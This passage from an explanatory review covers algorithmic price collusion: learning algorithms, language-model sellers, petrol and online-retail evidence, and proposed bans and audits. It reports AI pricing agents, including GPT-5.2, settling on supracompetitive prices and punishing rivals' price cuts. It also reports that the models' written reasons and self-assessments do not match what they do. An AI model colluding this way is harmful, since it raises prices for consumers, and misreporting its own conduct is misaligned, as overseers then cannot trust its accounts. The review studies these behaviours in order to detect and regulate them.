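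Firm II can do better by drawing high prices more often. Suppose it charges at least *x* with probability 0.37/*x*, for any *x* between 0.37 and 1. Firm I then earns about 0.37 on average whichever price in this range it charges. At 0.50, firm I makes the sale 74% of the time, and at 0.98, about 38% of the time. If firm II draws prices near 1 slightly more often, 0.98 becomes firm I's best price. Firm II then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and also earns about 0.37 on average, so the customer pays an average of about 0.74.

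Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated similar results for up to 200 possible prices. Their general proof is weaker, showing only that a firm pricing uniformly at random earns at least about 1% of the monopoly profit. But it applies to any no-regret algorithm, and prices remain well above the competitive level if firm II uses any strategy at least as profitable as random pricing. Firm I also benefits, because if firm II is earning a lot, it must often be charging high prices, and firm I could make a good profit by always charging somewhat less. A no-regret algorithm must earn about as much as firm I would by doing that.

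Neither firm seems unreasonable. Firm I charges the most profitable price against firm II's random prices. Firm II would earn more by always charging 0.97 if firm I kept charging 0.98, but firm I would learn to undercut 0.97. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that when firm I uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, firm II has a fixed set of random prices that earns about as much as any algorithm could, including algorithms that react to firm I. The two algorithms are therefore approximately best responses to each other.

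As with the faster rival, firm I's reaction acts partly like a threat, because it keeps firm II from always undercutting. But firm I is only looking for the most profitable price. The result also depends on firm II keeping to its random prices for a long time, and the model assumes that each firm can see the probabilities behind the other's prices. If both firms use no-swap-regret algorithms, prices become competitive. So low regret for one firm, a standard similar to that of Hartline and colleagues, is not enough to keep prices low if the other firm does something else.

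### Which high prices would an owner correct?

Calvano and colleagues expect owners to replace software that misses easy profits. In Asker and colleagues' market, an owner who cut the price one step from 8.39 would almost double their profit, which would be hard to overlook. Whether the cut is profitable in the long run depends on how the rival's software learns.

Suppose both firms in Banchio and Mantegazza's market are charging 2, and firm I's owner installs software that always charges 0.5. Firm I earns 1.25 per period instead of 1 until firm II's program switches to the low price, perhaps after a period or two. From then on, firm I earns about 0.625 per period. A patient owner who foresaw this would keep the original, faulty software.

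Programs that average over their whole history react much more slowly. Suppose two such programs have priced high in Harrington's market for 10,000 periods, each earning 4 per period, and firm I starts to undercut. Firm II now earns 1 per period at the high price. Without the bonus for rarely tried prices, its average profit at that price would take about 20,000 periods to fall to 2, the profit when both price low. Firm I would earn 6 in most of those periods, so correcting its mistake of pricing high would be very profitable.

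A punishment is harder to tell from a mistake when rivals keep learning. High prices between two programs without memory don't meet Harrington's definition of collusion. But if the rival's program learns quickly, a price cut today still lowers a firm's later profits, so the firm has the same reason not to cut as it would if the rival were punishing it.

In Brown and MacKay's model and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' equilibrium, each firm is already doing as well as it can given its rival's algorithm, so no owner would want to correct the high prices. These prices are neither genuine nor spurious collusion as Calvano and colleagues use the terms. Brown and MacKay call their equilibrium competitive, while Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without explicit threats. Banchio and Mantegazza already count spontaneous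 coupling as collusion. Lambin thinks that mistaking high prices for genuine collusion has led to misguided policy recommendations, and favours more direct intervention against supracompetitive prices.

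## Do language models that set prices retaliate?

Language models can settle on high prices within a few dozen periods, without the long training that Q-learning needs. Many of them write about price wars, but most of those that researchers have tested don't punish a rival for cutting its price. The main exception so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which only sometimes reaches cartel-like prices.

### How a language model sets a price

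A language model produces text in response to a *prompt*, the text a user sends it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had a model act as a seller by sending it a new prompt in every period. The prompt gives the seller's goal, its unit cost, the most any customer would pay, and both firms' prices and the seller's own sales and profits for up to 100 past periods. The model has no memory between prompts, so it also writes two short files, one of plans and one of insights, that are included in the next prompt. It then chooses a price.

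When GPT-4 was the only seller in a market, it found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with both files, but in only 6 of 12 without them.

A Q-learning program learns about retaliation only by experiencing it, whereas a language model has trained on a huge amount of text and can write about price wars before it sees any prices. Fish and colleagues think that publicly available antitrust documents may influence how the model sets prices, though nobody can yet trace its pricing to particular texts.

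Prior knowledge also saves time. In the simulations in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), most markets that settled did so within about 30 periods. If each period is a day, that is about a month, compared with 2,300 years for the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues.

### Small changes of wording

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 sellers compete for 300 periods in the logit duopoly from the Q-learning experiments. They used two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion, retaliation or that the rival was a program. Both told the model to explore pricing strategies and maximise long-run profit. The "profit" prompt also told it to do nothing to undermine profitability. The "undercutting" prompt suggested risky or aggressive experiments, and noted that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more.

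The researchers ran each version 21 times. Prices ended above the competitive price of 1.473 with both prompts, averaging 1.69 with the undercutting prompt. They were substantially higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.925, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The extra fact about sales in the undercutting prompt doesn't explain the difference, because models with the profit prompt answered yes all 20 times they were asked whether a lower price sells more.

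A third version of the prompt told the model that earlier profit is always better than later profit. Theory predicts less collusion among impatient firms, but the average price was 1.685, almost unchanged. The instruction was a weak test of the theory, because a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers its profit sooner. Patience mattered more in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), where prices rose by 57% with patient GPT-5-mini sellers and fell by 29% with sellers that cared little about the future.

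Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79, which gives a price index of collusion (CI) of about 0.70, but the profit gain was only about 43%. If every seller had charged 1.79, the profit gain would have been nearly 90%, so prices must have varied widely between runs or between the two sellers.

### Two indirect tests for punishment

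Fish and colleagues first tested for punishment by measuring how closely GPT-4's prices followed its rival's. With the profit prompt, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the seller's next price was about 0.01 lower, and the effect faded over several periods. With the undercutting prompt, the response was about a fifth as large. They consider these results consistent with a reward-punishment strategy.

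But a firm that isn't punishing anyone also lowers its price when its rival does, because the rival's cut reduces the firm's own most profitable price. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in this market a firm maximising only its current profit would respond to a rival's price cut of 0.10 by lowering its own price by about 0.04.

Suppose both firms charge 1.80, and one cuts its price to 1.62 for one period and then returns to 1.80. It gains 0.037 in the period of the cut. Its loss in the next period depends on how the rival responds.

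| The rival's response | Rival's next price | The firm's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price | 1.80 | 0 |
| Follows 10% of the cut, like GPT-4 with the profit prompt | 1.78 | 0.010 |
| Follows 37% of it, like a firm maximising current profit | 1.73 | 0.036 |
| Matches the cut | 1.62 | 0.098 |

If GPT-4's response fades as estimated, the firm loses about 0.02 in total from it, so the cut is still profitable. But the estimates come from ordinary price movements, and GPT-4 might respond differently to a large, sudden cut.

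Later results also weaken this test. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated it with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, although most were closer to the competitive price than to the monopoly price. But this time sellers followed their rivals more closely with the undercutting prompt, moving their prices by 17% of a rival's price change, compared with 8% with the profit prompt. If retaliation were keeping prices high, we would expect the stronger response with the profit prompt. Tran and Yu found a response of 21% in a model they had told to count only current profit, which gave it no reason to punish rivals.

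The other test used the models' written plans. Of 88,419 sentences that GPT-4 wrote, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from sellers with the profit prompt. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of each run, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and had the model choose a price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038.

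This experiment shows that a plan to avoid price wars makes GPT-4 charge more, but not that its rival would start one in response to a price cut. Two sellers could both keep their prices high to avoid retaliation that neither would carry out. In that case, an owner who cut the price would make more profit.

### Forcing a language model to cut its price

Tran and Yu adapted the forced-deviation test to language models, whose replies are partly random. They copied a running market, including the sellers' notes and the random numbers that would shape their next replies. In one copy they cut a seller's price by 10% for one period, then compared the rival's next price in the two copies. The test detected punishment by a model they had told to punish.

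Of nine models that had no such instruction, only GPT-5.2 punished the price cut. It matched the cut in full, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have matched 37% of it. GPT-5.2 did not do this when told in the prompt that only current profit counted. This is the best evidence so far that an off-the-shelf language model punishes price cuts. But only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. The results were also too noisy to show whether the cut was unprofitable.

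The other models' high prices seem to have come partly from how those models handle numbers. Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, which, like switching to a smaller currency unit, leaves the firms' incentives unchanged. The CI changed in six of the seven cases they tested. It fell from 0.96 to 0.25 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.85 to slightly below zero for Phi-4. If a reward-punishment strategy had kept these prices high, changing the unit should not have affected the CI.

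A language model is harder to test completely than a Q-learning program, whose small table lets a computer find the most profitable deviation exactly. A language model's price depends on dozens of past prices and on its own notes, which creates too many situations to list. Researchers can therefore test only some price cuts, and Tran and Yu acknowledge that a one-period test could miss a strategy that punishes only large or lasting cuts.

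Convincing evidence of punishment would therefore have to show that prices are high, that the rival responds to a price cut more strongly than a firm maximising current profit would, and that cuts of different sizes and lengths lose money for the firm making them. The response should also disappear when future profit doesn't count. GPT-5.2's response is the right size and depends on future profit, but the evidence on the other points is weak or mixed.

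### Can a model learn to punish?

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by trial and error, adjusting them to favour choices that had earned more. Models trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one and ignored their rivals. Those trained against a rival using tit-for-tat learned to keep their prices high, but didn't respond when someone undercut them. Those trained against a rival that often cheated learned to match its price cuts.

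The researchers then paired each trained model with its own copy. In their main example, the pair trained against tit-for-tat and the pair trained against the cheater both charged about 2.00, twice their cost, and earned almost the same profit. But a 10% price cut raised the deviator's profit by 39% of one period's competitive profit in the first pair and lowered it by 18% in the second. Neither pair's prices moved, so nobody could have used their price records to distinguish them.

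Matching price cuts was only a weak deterrent. It made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. No model discovered the severe price war that would have stopped the cheater, because they hardly ever tried one. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the models learned to start them, but mostly in situations similar to the forced ones.

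### Four sellers and different models

Lee placed four sellers in a logit market with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The cheapest models from four companies set the sellers' prices, with reasoning switched off or at its minimum. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The first two columns below describe markets in which all four sellers used the same model, and the last two cover every market that included the model.

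| Model | Profit gain | Average price | Notes mentioning a price war | Cuts its price after a new undercut (after period 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 4% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 26% | 22% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 53% | 31% |
| GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 | 4% | 30% |

GPT-5 nano earned less than the competitive profit because its prices drifted far above the monopoly price in 14 of 20 runs.

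After period 30, the two most profitable models responded to undercuts least often, the opposite of what we would expect if retaliation kept prices high. This doesn't rule out punishment, because some of the undercuts were only a cent or so, and both models had cut their prices after about half of new undercuts in the first 30 periods. Lee did not force any price cuts, so the experiment can't show how the models would have responded to a large one.

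Identical models may also have less need to coordinate. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, so four copies of either model started at the same high price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at 3.00, which no cartel would choose because each firm earned less than half the competitive profit at that price.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached a profit gain of 92%, and Gemini with DeepSeek reached 73%. The gain was only 33% for Claude with DeepSeek, and 2% with one seller of each kind. Gemini acted as the leader, because it opened highest and stopped cutting while prices were still high. In the markets they shared, DeepSeek undercut Gemini, charging 1.79 on average to Gemini's 1.85, and earned more, with a profit gain of 87% to Gemini's 59%.

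Gemini rarely retaliated against these small undercuts once prices had settled. It still earned far more than it would have under competition, so a price war might have cost it more than it would have recovered. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* describes a similar pattern between models of different sizes, in which the larger model sets the high price and the smaller one follows.

### Do the written reasons explain the prices?

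A seller's notes can be a poor guide to what it is doing. Lee's Gemini sellers described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes when they were stuck at 3.00. DeepSeek sellers described tacit collusion both when prices had settled near the competitive level and when prices were well above it. Among markets where every seller used the same model, Claude sellers earned the highest profits, though they hardly mentioned price wars in their notes.

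Tran and Yu found a similar mismatch. Some models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their replies, but none of them retaliated. GPT-5.2, which mentioned them in 46% of its replies, did retaliate.

Lee treats the notes only as description, because earlier research found that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer. The GPT-4 experiment is stronger evidence, since the researchers changed the plans and observed different prices. But the inserted sentences moved prices by only a small part of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices, and erasing the insights may have contributed to the change.

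Asking the model directly is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not. A seller could accept that answer in good faith and still end up with supracompetitive prices. A model's note about avoiding price wars gives an investigator good reason to run a forced-deviation test, but it can't replace the test.

### Warnings, penalties and an extra seller

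Garra tried three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, with seven runs for each prompt. The table gives the average CI.

| | Profit prompt | Undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| A warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| A penalty for high prices | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| An extra seller that prices at random | −0.37 | −0.57 |

With the profit prompt, the warning more than halved the CI, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price. A firm can leave out such a warning as easily as it can add one. The warning may also work differently on other models, given how much small changes in wording affect prices.

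The penalty reduced a seller's profit by more the larger its overcharge was and the longer it lasted. The sellers were shown only the lower profit, and their plans gave no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator was involved. The penalty doesn't depend on why prices are high, so it could work whether the cause is a punishment strategy or a mistake. But the regulator has to know the competitive price, which is easy to calculate in a simulation and much harder to estimate in a real market.

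The extra seller charged about 1.47 on average and did not respond to the others. Adding it lowered the competitive price to about 1.38, but the two language models charged even less, 1.33 with the profit prompt and 1.29 with the undercutting prompt. Part of the fall in prices came from ordinary competition with another firm. But the models' prices went from above the competitive level to below it, where they could have earned more by pricing differently.

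## What do real markets and mixed human–algorithm experiments show?

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where margins rose by more than a third after both stations in a two-station market apparently adopted pricing software. Studies of online shops have found both higher and lower prices. Researchers can rarely see the software, so they usually infer what it does from the prices.

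### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, so rivals can follow each other's prices closely. Pricing software that learns became widely available around 2017, but no public record lists the stations that use it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore took sudden changes in how a station set its prices as a sign that it had adopted the software.

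The January 2021 version of the study looked for breaks in three measures: the number of price changes per day, their average size, and how quickly a station responded to a rival. It counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. This gave 3,323 adopters, over half of which changed their behaviour in spring or summer 2017. Clark and Ershov's 2023 summary of a later version describes four measures, including responses to crude oil prices and the weather, and puts adopters at about 20% of stations.

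Stations that adopted the software differed from other stations. They had more competitors, for example, and a manager might have bought the software because margins were already changing. To deal with this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of other stations in its brand that had adopted. A brand's head office can help its stations install software, but conditions in one postcode are unlikely to be the reason it does.

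A simple comparison without this step shows almost no effect on margins. The result therefore depends on the assumption that a brand's adoption affected its stations' margins only through the software. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, head offices changed their pricing policies at the same time.

| Situation | Change in average margin per litre (2021 version) |
|---|---|
| Adopter with no competitor in its postcode | No clear change |
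| Adopter with competitors | +0.9 cents (11%) |
| Two-station postcode, one adopts | No clear change |
| Two-station postcode, both adopt | +3.2 cents (38%) |

Average margins hardly changed at stations without competitors, which suggests that the software raised margins elsewhere by weakening competition. If it had done so only by forecasting demand or tracking wholesale costs better, stations without competitors should have gained too. The published version found the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software.

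The 38% figure comes from only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, the ones where both stations adopted. The margin of error is therefore wide, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 5.5 cents.

### Did the petrol software learn to answer price cuts?

The 2021 version also followed two-station markets over time. The last column below shows how often the station that usually charged more had the lower average price for the day.

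| Time since both stations adopted | Margin per litre | Chance that a station follows a rival's cut within five minutes | Share of days on which the dearer station is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 cents | +6 points | −3 points |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 cents | +8 points | −6 points |
| Over 12 months | +3.9 cents | +23 points | −21 points |

Assad and colleagues infer that the programs met each price cut with a cut of their own, and so each learned that undercutting would be unprofitable. A fall in wholesale prices could also make both stations cut their prices within minutes of each other. But if better tracking of costs were the whole explanation, stations should also have become quicker to follow price rises, and they did not.

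This is direct evidence of a response to price cuts in a real market, but it does not establish punishment. The researchers measured whether the rival cut its price, not by how much. A firm that maximises only its current profit also charges less when its rival does, and software may help it do so sooner. The researchers also used response time to help identify adopters, so some of the faster matching may come from that selection. Selection is unlikely to explain all of it, because matching increased very little where only one station adopted.

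The fall in undercutting is harder to interpret. If the usually cheaper station matches every price cut within minutes, the usually more expensive one will rarely have the lower average price for the day, however often it tries to undercut. The final estimate is also too large to take literally. In markets without adopters, the usually more expensive station was cheaper on only about 10% of days, so that share could hardly fall by 21 percentage points.

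Assad and colleagues link the delay of about a year to the slow learning in simulations. But the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues took 850,000 periods to settle, while stations whose number of price changes rose abruptly then made about nine changes a day, or 3,300 a year. Either the petrol software learned in some other way, or the delay had another cause. Clark and Ershov note that such software first trains on past data, which would save some time. Managers may also have taken a while to trust the software.

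The researchers considered two explanations that don't involve punishment. If one station's faster reactions had raised prices, as in Brown and MacKay's model, margins should have increased where only one station adopted a pricing program, and they did not. If the programs had failed to learn to compete, the researchers expected margins to start high and perhaps fall later. The second argument is weaker because some programs that cannot punish, such as those in Hansen, Misra and Pai's two-price market, also move gradually towards high prices.

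The data also do not show which software each station used, or whether a manager could overrule it. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If both stations in a market had the same supplier, the high margins might reflect how that supplier designed its product rather than anything two separate programs learned about each other. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

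### Amazon sellers who raise their prices at intervals

Online sellers often use much simpler programs. A typical rule charges slightly less than the cheapest rival until the price reaches the seller's chosen minimum. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that firms cut their prices by about 17% when they started using repricing tools, and that market prices fell by about 10%.

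Two sellers who keep undercutting each other soon reach their minimum prices. To avoid this, software companies developed "resetting" rules, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to follow. Suppose the two bookshops, which pay $10 per book, take turns to change their prices, and one customer per turn buys from the cheaper shop. Shop I always undercuts by $1 but never charges less than $11. Shop II also undercuts by $1, but jumps to $20 whenever undercutting would take its price below $14.

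Shop I responds to the jump by charging $19, and the price then falls by $1 a turn to $13. It stays there for one more turn while shop II resets. Customers pay about $15.60 on average. Over each eight-turn cycle, shop I earns $27 and shop II earns $18. If shop II used the same rule as shop I, both would end up charging $11, and each would earn $4 over eight turns.

Musolff finds that in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. In a model of sellers who delegate pricing to such rules, the average price over the cycle is the monopoly price. But these cycles were relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using repricing software.

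The Amazon sellers' rules respond to undercutting by undercutting in return. But in the example, shop I would undercut shop II at any price above shop I's minimum, whether or not shop II had just cut its price. Shop II can raise prices without either shop threatening a price war, because shop I reliably follows it back up.

### Bol.com and online pharmacies

In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi (2021) studied about 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. The price in the Buy Box, the offer that the site displays most prominently, was particularly high when two algorithms competed in a market with a medium number of sellers. Algorithms lowered the price when there were many sellers.

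Algorithms also lowered prices when there was only one seller. Wieting and Sapi suggest that managers could not adjust the prices of so many products by hand, and that the software corrected some prices that were too high. So software can change prices for reasons unrelated to competition, which makes monopoly markets a useful comparison.

Wieting and Sapi consider their results consistent with collusion and identify several pricing patterns that economists often associate with it. But high prices when two algorithms compete could also come from the algorithms' price experiments happening to coincide, and such prices do not show that a price cut would have been unprofitable. If any of these programs did retaliate, a person may well have written the rule. *Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) reports that Wieting and Sapi found mostly unsophisticated software built from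 if-then statements. *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) describes a wider market with products that range from fixed rules to self-learning programs.

Fourberg, Marques Magalhaes and Wiewiorra (2022), in *They Are Among Us*, collected hourly prices for 236 allergy medicines and painkillers from 39 online retailers in Germany. They grouped the retailers by whether prices changed hourly or faster, daily, weekly, or with no regular pattern. Prices were about 6% higher with each step towards slower or irregular updating. Fourberg and colleagues conclude that their data do not support the fear that algorithms lead to collusive prices.

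The comparison doesn't establish that conclusion. In Brown and MacKay's model, the faster firm charges less than its rival, but its speed raises both firms' prices. So finding that faster retailers charge less doesn't rule out that their software raised prices.

Four of the pharmacies belonged to the same parent company. Their prices were nearly identical, moved up and down together within hours, and always kept the same order from most expensive to cheapest. Fourberg and colleagues think one algorithm set a core price and adjusted it slightly for each shop. The pattern looks like close coordination between competitors, and they warn that independent competitors who bought the same software could end up with a similar one. They did not test how any retailer responded to being undercut.

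More recent work on Amazon suggests that the effect depends on how people shop. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, study algorithms that set both prices and advertising. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that these algorithms raise prices when shoppers compare more products. Zhao's presentation of the research reports that the algorithms can benefit consumers who consider only a few products, and finds evidence of this on Amazon. It infers which sellers use algorithms from how closely their prices move together, but a shared change in costs can also cause this.

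### People against an algorithm

In a laboratory, researchers know exactly which rule the algorithm follows. Normann and Sternberg had groups of three sellers repeatedly choose between a high price of 100 and a low price of 60. The table gives a seller's profit in one round.

| | Both rivals price high | One rival prices high | Both rivals price low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller prices high** | 800 | 0 | 0 |
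| **Seller prices low** | 1,440 | 720 | 480 |

Some groups consisted of three people. In others, an algorithm set one seller's price, using a version of tit-for-tat. It priced high in the first round. After that, its chance of pricing high equalled the share of its rivals that had priced high in the previous round, so if only one of the two people priced low, the algorithm had a 50% chance of pricing low in the next round.

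Prices were significantly higher in groups with the algorithm than in all-human groups. The algorithm raised every seller's profits, but the seller who used it earned significantly less than the other two. This is probably because its strategy was to start with a high price and be forgiving, and a seller who prices high earns nothing if anyone else prices low. A firm might therefore prefer that its rivals install such a program rather than do so itself. Participants behaved much the same whether they knew an algorithm was present or knew only that there was a 50% chance of one.

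The algorithm's advantage in raising prices is that it always starts by cooperating, so each person has one less rival to worry about. That fits the finding in all-human experiments that people cooperate more when they need less confidence in each other. A stronger threat of punishment does not explain the higher prices. In an earlier version of the paper, *Hybrid Collusion* (2021), Normann and Sternberg calculate that three sellers using grim trigger can sustain the high price if the discount factor is at least 2/3. Replacing one of them with the algorithm raises this minimum slightly, to about 0.69, because the algorithm sometimes overlooks a price cut. In markets with four sellers, the algorithm made no significant difference.

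People have also played against algorithms that learned their own rules, in experiments by Tobias Werner and by Schauer and Schnurr. According to Fourberg and colleagues, both experiments found that prices were above the competitive level whenever algorithms took part, but lower in mixed groups than in groups of only people or only algorithms. They also report that in Werner's experiment, adding sellers reduced prices more when algorithms were involved. Programs that learn by playing each other may collude poorly with people, much as the simulated programs did badly with unfamiliar rivals.

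Even when people make the final decision, an algorithm's advice to collude can lower prices if the punishment it recommends is too mild. In *Algorithmic Price Recommendations and Collusion*, an algorithm recommended prices to three human sellers, who took the advice into account but were free to ignore it. Market prices fell when one algorithm recommended only a soft punishment after someone deviated. When another recommended a subgame-perfect equilibrium strategy, outcomes varied more, and some were more collusive.

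### Why prices rarely reveal a strategy

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) cites the petrol, pharmacy and marketplace studies as evidence that algorithmic collusion is a real risk. The petrol study supports this best, but none of the field studies shows that a threat of punishment kept prices high.

Sivachandran and Paleja also prove a result that helps explain why this is so difficult. If a punishment strategy sustains high prices between two firms, a firm must price differently after its rival deviates than after its rival complies. They measure this difference on a scale from 0 to 1. Under grim trigger in Harrington's two-price market, the difference is 1, because the firm always prices high until its rival cuts its price and always prices low afterwards.

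To measure this difference in a real market, a researcher must know which price changes were deviations. A petrol station might cut its price to undercut a rival, to pass on cheaper wholesale petrol or to attract drivers on a quiet afternoon. Misclassifying these cuts makes punishment harder to detect. If up to 10% of the periods in each group are misclassified, the smallest difference that a punishment strategy must produce falls by 0.2.

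To prove punishment, a researcher who finds a difference would still have to show, as with the language models, that the response was stronger than that of a firm maximising current profit. This requires good estimates of costs and demand.

Successful collusion makes the problem worse, because it leaves few price cuts to study. The cuts that do occur may be unusual, since a firm is most likely to undercut when it expects its rival not to notice or react. The recorded responses may therefore be milder than the response to a cut made at a random moment. An accidental price cut, such as one caused by a software fault, would come closer to a forced-deviation test, because the firm would not have chosen its timing.

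## What can competition authorities do about punishment strategies?

Harrington's proposed law relies on an authority's ability to test how a pricing program responds to a price cut. Other researchers propose auditing sellers' records, changing the rules of online marketplaces or changing how the programs learn. The American cases so far have instead targeted competitors that share pricing software and private data.

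### Banning certain pricing algorithms

Harrington proposes an outright ban on pricing algorithms with certain properties that support prices above the competitive level. A firm would break the law by using such an algorithm, so nobody would have to prove an agreement between firms. The firm could still charge any price.

An authority could look for a banned property by reading the program's code or by running the program on chosen data. Reading works for Q-learning, because the table of estimates gives the program's preferred price in every situation. It doesn't work for programs based on large neural networks, whose code reveals little about why they choose a price. For those, the authority could hold costs and demand fixed, change only the rivals' prices and record the response. Harrington warns that there may be too many situations to test, and that the program may have changed since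 its prices looked suspicious. The audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also suggests that a response that makes a one-period price cut unprofitable may not deter a longer one, so the authority would have to test both.

It would also have to decide which properties to ban. Harrington suggests comparing possible bans by their *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = share of collusive algorithms that the ban catches / share of competitive algorithms that it catches.

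Suppose there are 1,000 pricing algorithms, of which 100 are collusive and 900 are competitive. The figures below are invented.

| Banned property | Collusive algorithms caught | Competitive algorithms caught | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to rivals' past prices | 95 | 540 | 1.6 |
| Answers a price cut with a bigger cut than current profit justifies | 70 | 45 | 14 |
| Does so for at least five periods | 20 | 9 | 20 |

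The broadest ban catches nearly all the collusive algorithms, but also more than five competitive ones for each collusive one. The narrowest has the highest ratio but misses 80 of the 100 collusive algorithms, so Harrington wants a reasonably high ratio, not the highest possible one. The result also depends on how common collusion is. If only 10 of the 1,000 algorithms were collusive, the middle ban would catch 7 of them along with about 50 competitive ones.

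Harrington is fairly optimistic that a good ban exists. Firms buy pricing software to estimate demand, react quickly to market conditions and tailor prices to customers, and none of these uses requires influencing rivals' future prices. Some of them may hinder collusion, because random price experiments make coordination harder and rivals can't easily monitor prices that differ from one customer to the next.

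But competitive programs also respond to rivals' prices. In the logit market, when a rival cuts its price, a seller that cares only about current profit cuts its own by more than a third as much. Harrington says he would not ban all such responses in practice, although doing so would be right in his two-price market. To enforce a narrower ban, like the second one in the table, the authority must know how far a competitive seller would have cut its price, which requires good estimates of costs and demand.

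He therefore describes the ban as a research programme. Researchers would train many programs in simulated markets, look for properties that appear only when prices are supracompetitive, and train the programs again with those properties prohibited. If prices fell where they had been high and stayed the same elsewhere, the ban would be worth considering. In the United States, he thinks the legal basis could be Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't require an agreement. In cartel cases, the commission has used it mainly against firms that invited a rival to collude when nobody could show that the rival had accepted.

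### Auditing what a seller could have earned

Under Hartline, Long and Zhang's standard, a seller that makes the best use of its information is not colluding, which leads to a different kind of test. Their audit measures *calibrated regret*, which is how much more a seller would have earned by replacing each price it charged with a better one, if its rivals' prices had been the same. This is close to the swap regret described earlier.

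In Harrington's two-price market, two sellers that both price high earn 4 each. Either could have earned 6 by pricing low, so each has a regret of 2 per period and fails the audit. If both price low, neither has any regret and both pass. The audit ignores how the rival would have reacted in later periods, so a seller can't justify a high price by saying it feared a price war.

The auditor needs the seller's costs, prices and sales, and the probability with which its program chose each price. If the program prices low at random in one period out of ten, its profits in those periods show what the low price would have earned in the others. A program that always charges the same price provides no such comparison, so the 2024 version of the audit worked only for programs that had some chance of choosing every price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025)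 drops this requirement. It calculates the highest regret consistent with the seller's data, so a seller that has tried few prices can be audited, but missing data count against it.

Applying the audit's definition to the kinds of high price that appear in the simulations gives these results:

| Why the price is high | Result of the audit |
|---|---|
| Both sellers use grim trigger | Both fail |
| Both programs stopped looking for a better price too early | Both fail |
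| One seller prices at random and the other learns to respond | The random seller fails and the learner passes |
| One seller reacts faster than the other | The faster seller passes; the slower one has a small regret |
| Products differ, so the competitive price is above cost | Both pass |

The slower seller could have earned about 1.6% more if the faster seller's price had stayed the same. This gain disappears if the auditor assumes the faster seller would adjust its price within the period.

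An audit of this kind can therefore catch high prices whether or not a threat sustains them. It can also catch firms that have done no harm, since a seller that misjudges demand and charges too little also has regret. The audit also depends on sellers reporting their costs honestly. In the logit market, where each unit costs 1, a seller charging the monopoly price of 1.925 would pass if it persuaded the auditor that its unit cost was 1.53. To address this, Hartline, Wang and Zhang suggest that the authority accept only costs within a reasonable range for the industry.

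A seller passes the audit only if it responds to its rivals' current prices as if they would not react later. This requirement comes close to the kind of order that Judge Breyer thought no court could enforce. A manager might find it impossible to follow, but a programmer can write software that does. Sivachandran and Paleja object that audits detect collusion without preventing it. However, a large enough penalty for failing would give firms a reason to choose software that passes.

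### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

Online marketplaces decide which sellers a buyer sees, so they can reward a price cut directly. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give cheaper sellers more exposure.

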